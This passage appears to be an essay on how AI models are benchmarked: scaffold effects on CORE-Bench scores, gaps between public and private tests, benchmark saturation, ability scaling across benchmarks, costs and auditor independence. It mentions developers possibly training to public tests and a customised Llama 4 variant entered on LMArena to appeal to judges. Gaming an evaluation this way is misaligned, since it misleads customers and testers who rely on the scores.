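HAL ran into this problem in late 2025. Its common scaffold for CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing scientific results, was CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the HAL team, describes what happened when an outside researcher tried Anthropic's scaffold instead. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* lists these results:

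| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Anthropic's new model scored lower than its predecessor in the common scaffold but much higher in Claude Code. Each model ran the 45 tasks once in each scaffold. The older model solved four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in the common scaffold, which could be chance, but the newer one solved 16 more, which is too large a difference to be chance.

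The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, so one scaffold would be fair to all models. It isn't sure why this assumption failed here. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's in the other, so testing with either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models.

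Given this objection, a single neutral scaffold can't show which model is better in general, but controlled comparisons are still useful. Many customers build their own software around a model and need to know whether it works well in a scaffold its developer didn't design. Testers can also use several scaffolds, as OpenAI recommends and Epoch has begun to do. A result is hard to dismiss if the same model wins in both its own scaffold and its rival's.

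Even ordinary settings, such as the prompt, can raise the problem. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, on its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The five models in its main table all scored between 95% and 100% on those tests, so the prompt could easily have determined GLM-5.2's rank.

### Training to the test

A test that decides the rankings gives developers a reason to train for it, though private tasks make this harder. CAISI's PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, is private, and its results differ sharply from those on the public SWE-bench Verified:

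| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |

GLM-5.2 is 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test and 18 behind on the private one. Training on public tasks could explain the wider gap, but rewriting a program also requires different skills from repairing a bug. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 switch order between the two tests, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether familiarity with the public tasks or a difference in skill is responsible.

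A private test may not stay private, because a company could in principle record the questions a tester sends to its servers. CAISI avoided this with GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on its own machines, which isn't possible with the leading American models. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks for its test of office software, but outsiders can't check those tasks for the kind of faults found in SWE-bench Verified.

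### When everyone gets full marks

Benchmarks also become too easy. The best score on CORE-Bench Hard was about 20% when it was released. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after the benchmark's creators corrected grading errors that had gone unnoticed while models were weaker, and they declared the benchmark solved. HAL's paper had come out only two months earlier. If an agreement on test conditions took years to negotiate, as the film standards did, the test could easily have stopped distinguishing between models by the time the agreement was reached.

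Testers can replace the tasks without losing all continuity. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, in which students who sat different papers can share one scale if enough questions overlap. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks for its DeepSeek report, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

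The formula allows CAISI to retire an old benchmark and add a new one while keeping earlier models on the scale. But it gives each model a single ability score, which implies that a model stronger than another on any task is stronger on all of them. This isn't true of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The scale is reasonable for tracking broad progress over years but much less reliable for choosing between two close competitors.

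### Cost, access and independence

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on runs for Princeton University's HAL. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because that run alone would have cost about $20,000. These sums are small for a leading developer but large for a university, and they don't include pay for the staff who maintain the software. HAL now carries a notice that the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

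Developers could pay for the testing, but then the testers would depend on them. OpenAI and Google gave HAL free use of their models. OpenAI has a closer connection to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and, unlike other developers, can see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch still published the o3 result that embarrassed OpenAI, so funding doesn't always secure a favourable score. Auditors would be more independent if they had several funders and no developers on their boards.

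Scores that appear weeks after a launch get less attention, so auditors need access beforehand. They then have to trust that the model they receive is the one customers will get. In 2025, for example, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had been customised to appeal to human judges. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and planned to test the standard version. An auditor could check for a substitution by repeating part of the test after release with an ordinary customer account, much as Weston bought its film in shops.

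### Who could get developers to agree

A developer that expects to do well in a standard setup has a reason to volunteer, and its competitors then have to explain why they won't. This worked with cars after Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could meet the criteria for the top rating, but a Volvo did so within months, and others followed because good ratings helped to sell cars. A developer whose lead depends on its own scaffold has a reason not to volunteer, though dual reporting would let it publish its score with that scaffold too.

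Large customers could apply more pressure by refusing to sign a contract until an outside tester has tested the model. Many already test models on their own work, so a shared result would save them some effort. They would probably care more about the finished product's score than about a controlled comparison.

Governments can test downloadable models without permission. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. Governments need developers' help to test closed models. With that help, CAISI tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. OpenAI has also given METR and Apollo Research, another safety tester, access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

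These are arrangements between particular developers and particular testers, and they mostly concern safety. Developers follow no common rules for the scores they advertise at launch. In one week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that the published figures made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at coding than GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind, but that the companies said very little about how they ran the tests.

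Developers could start without a new auditing body by agreeing on one setup for each of a few public benchmarks, running their current models in those setups and publishing the results together. Each company could still advertise the scores its models get with its own scaffold.
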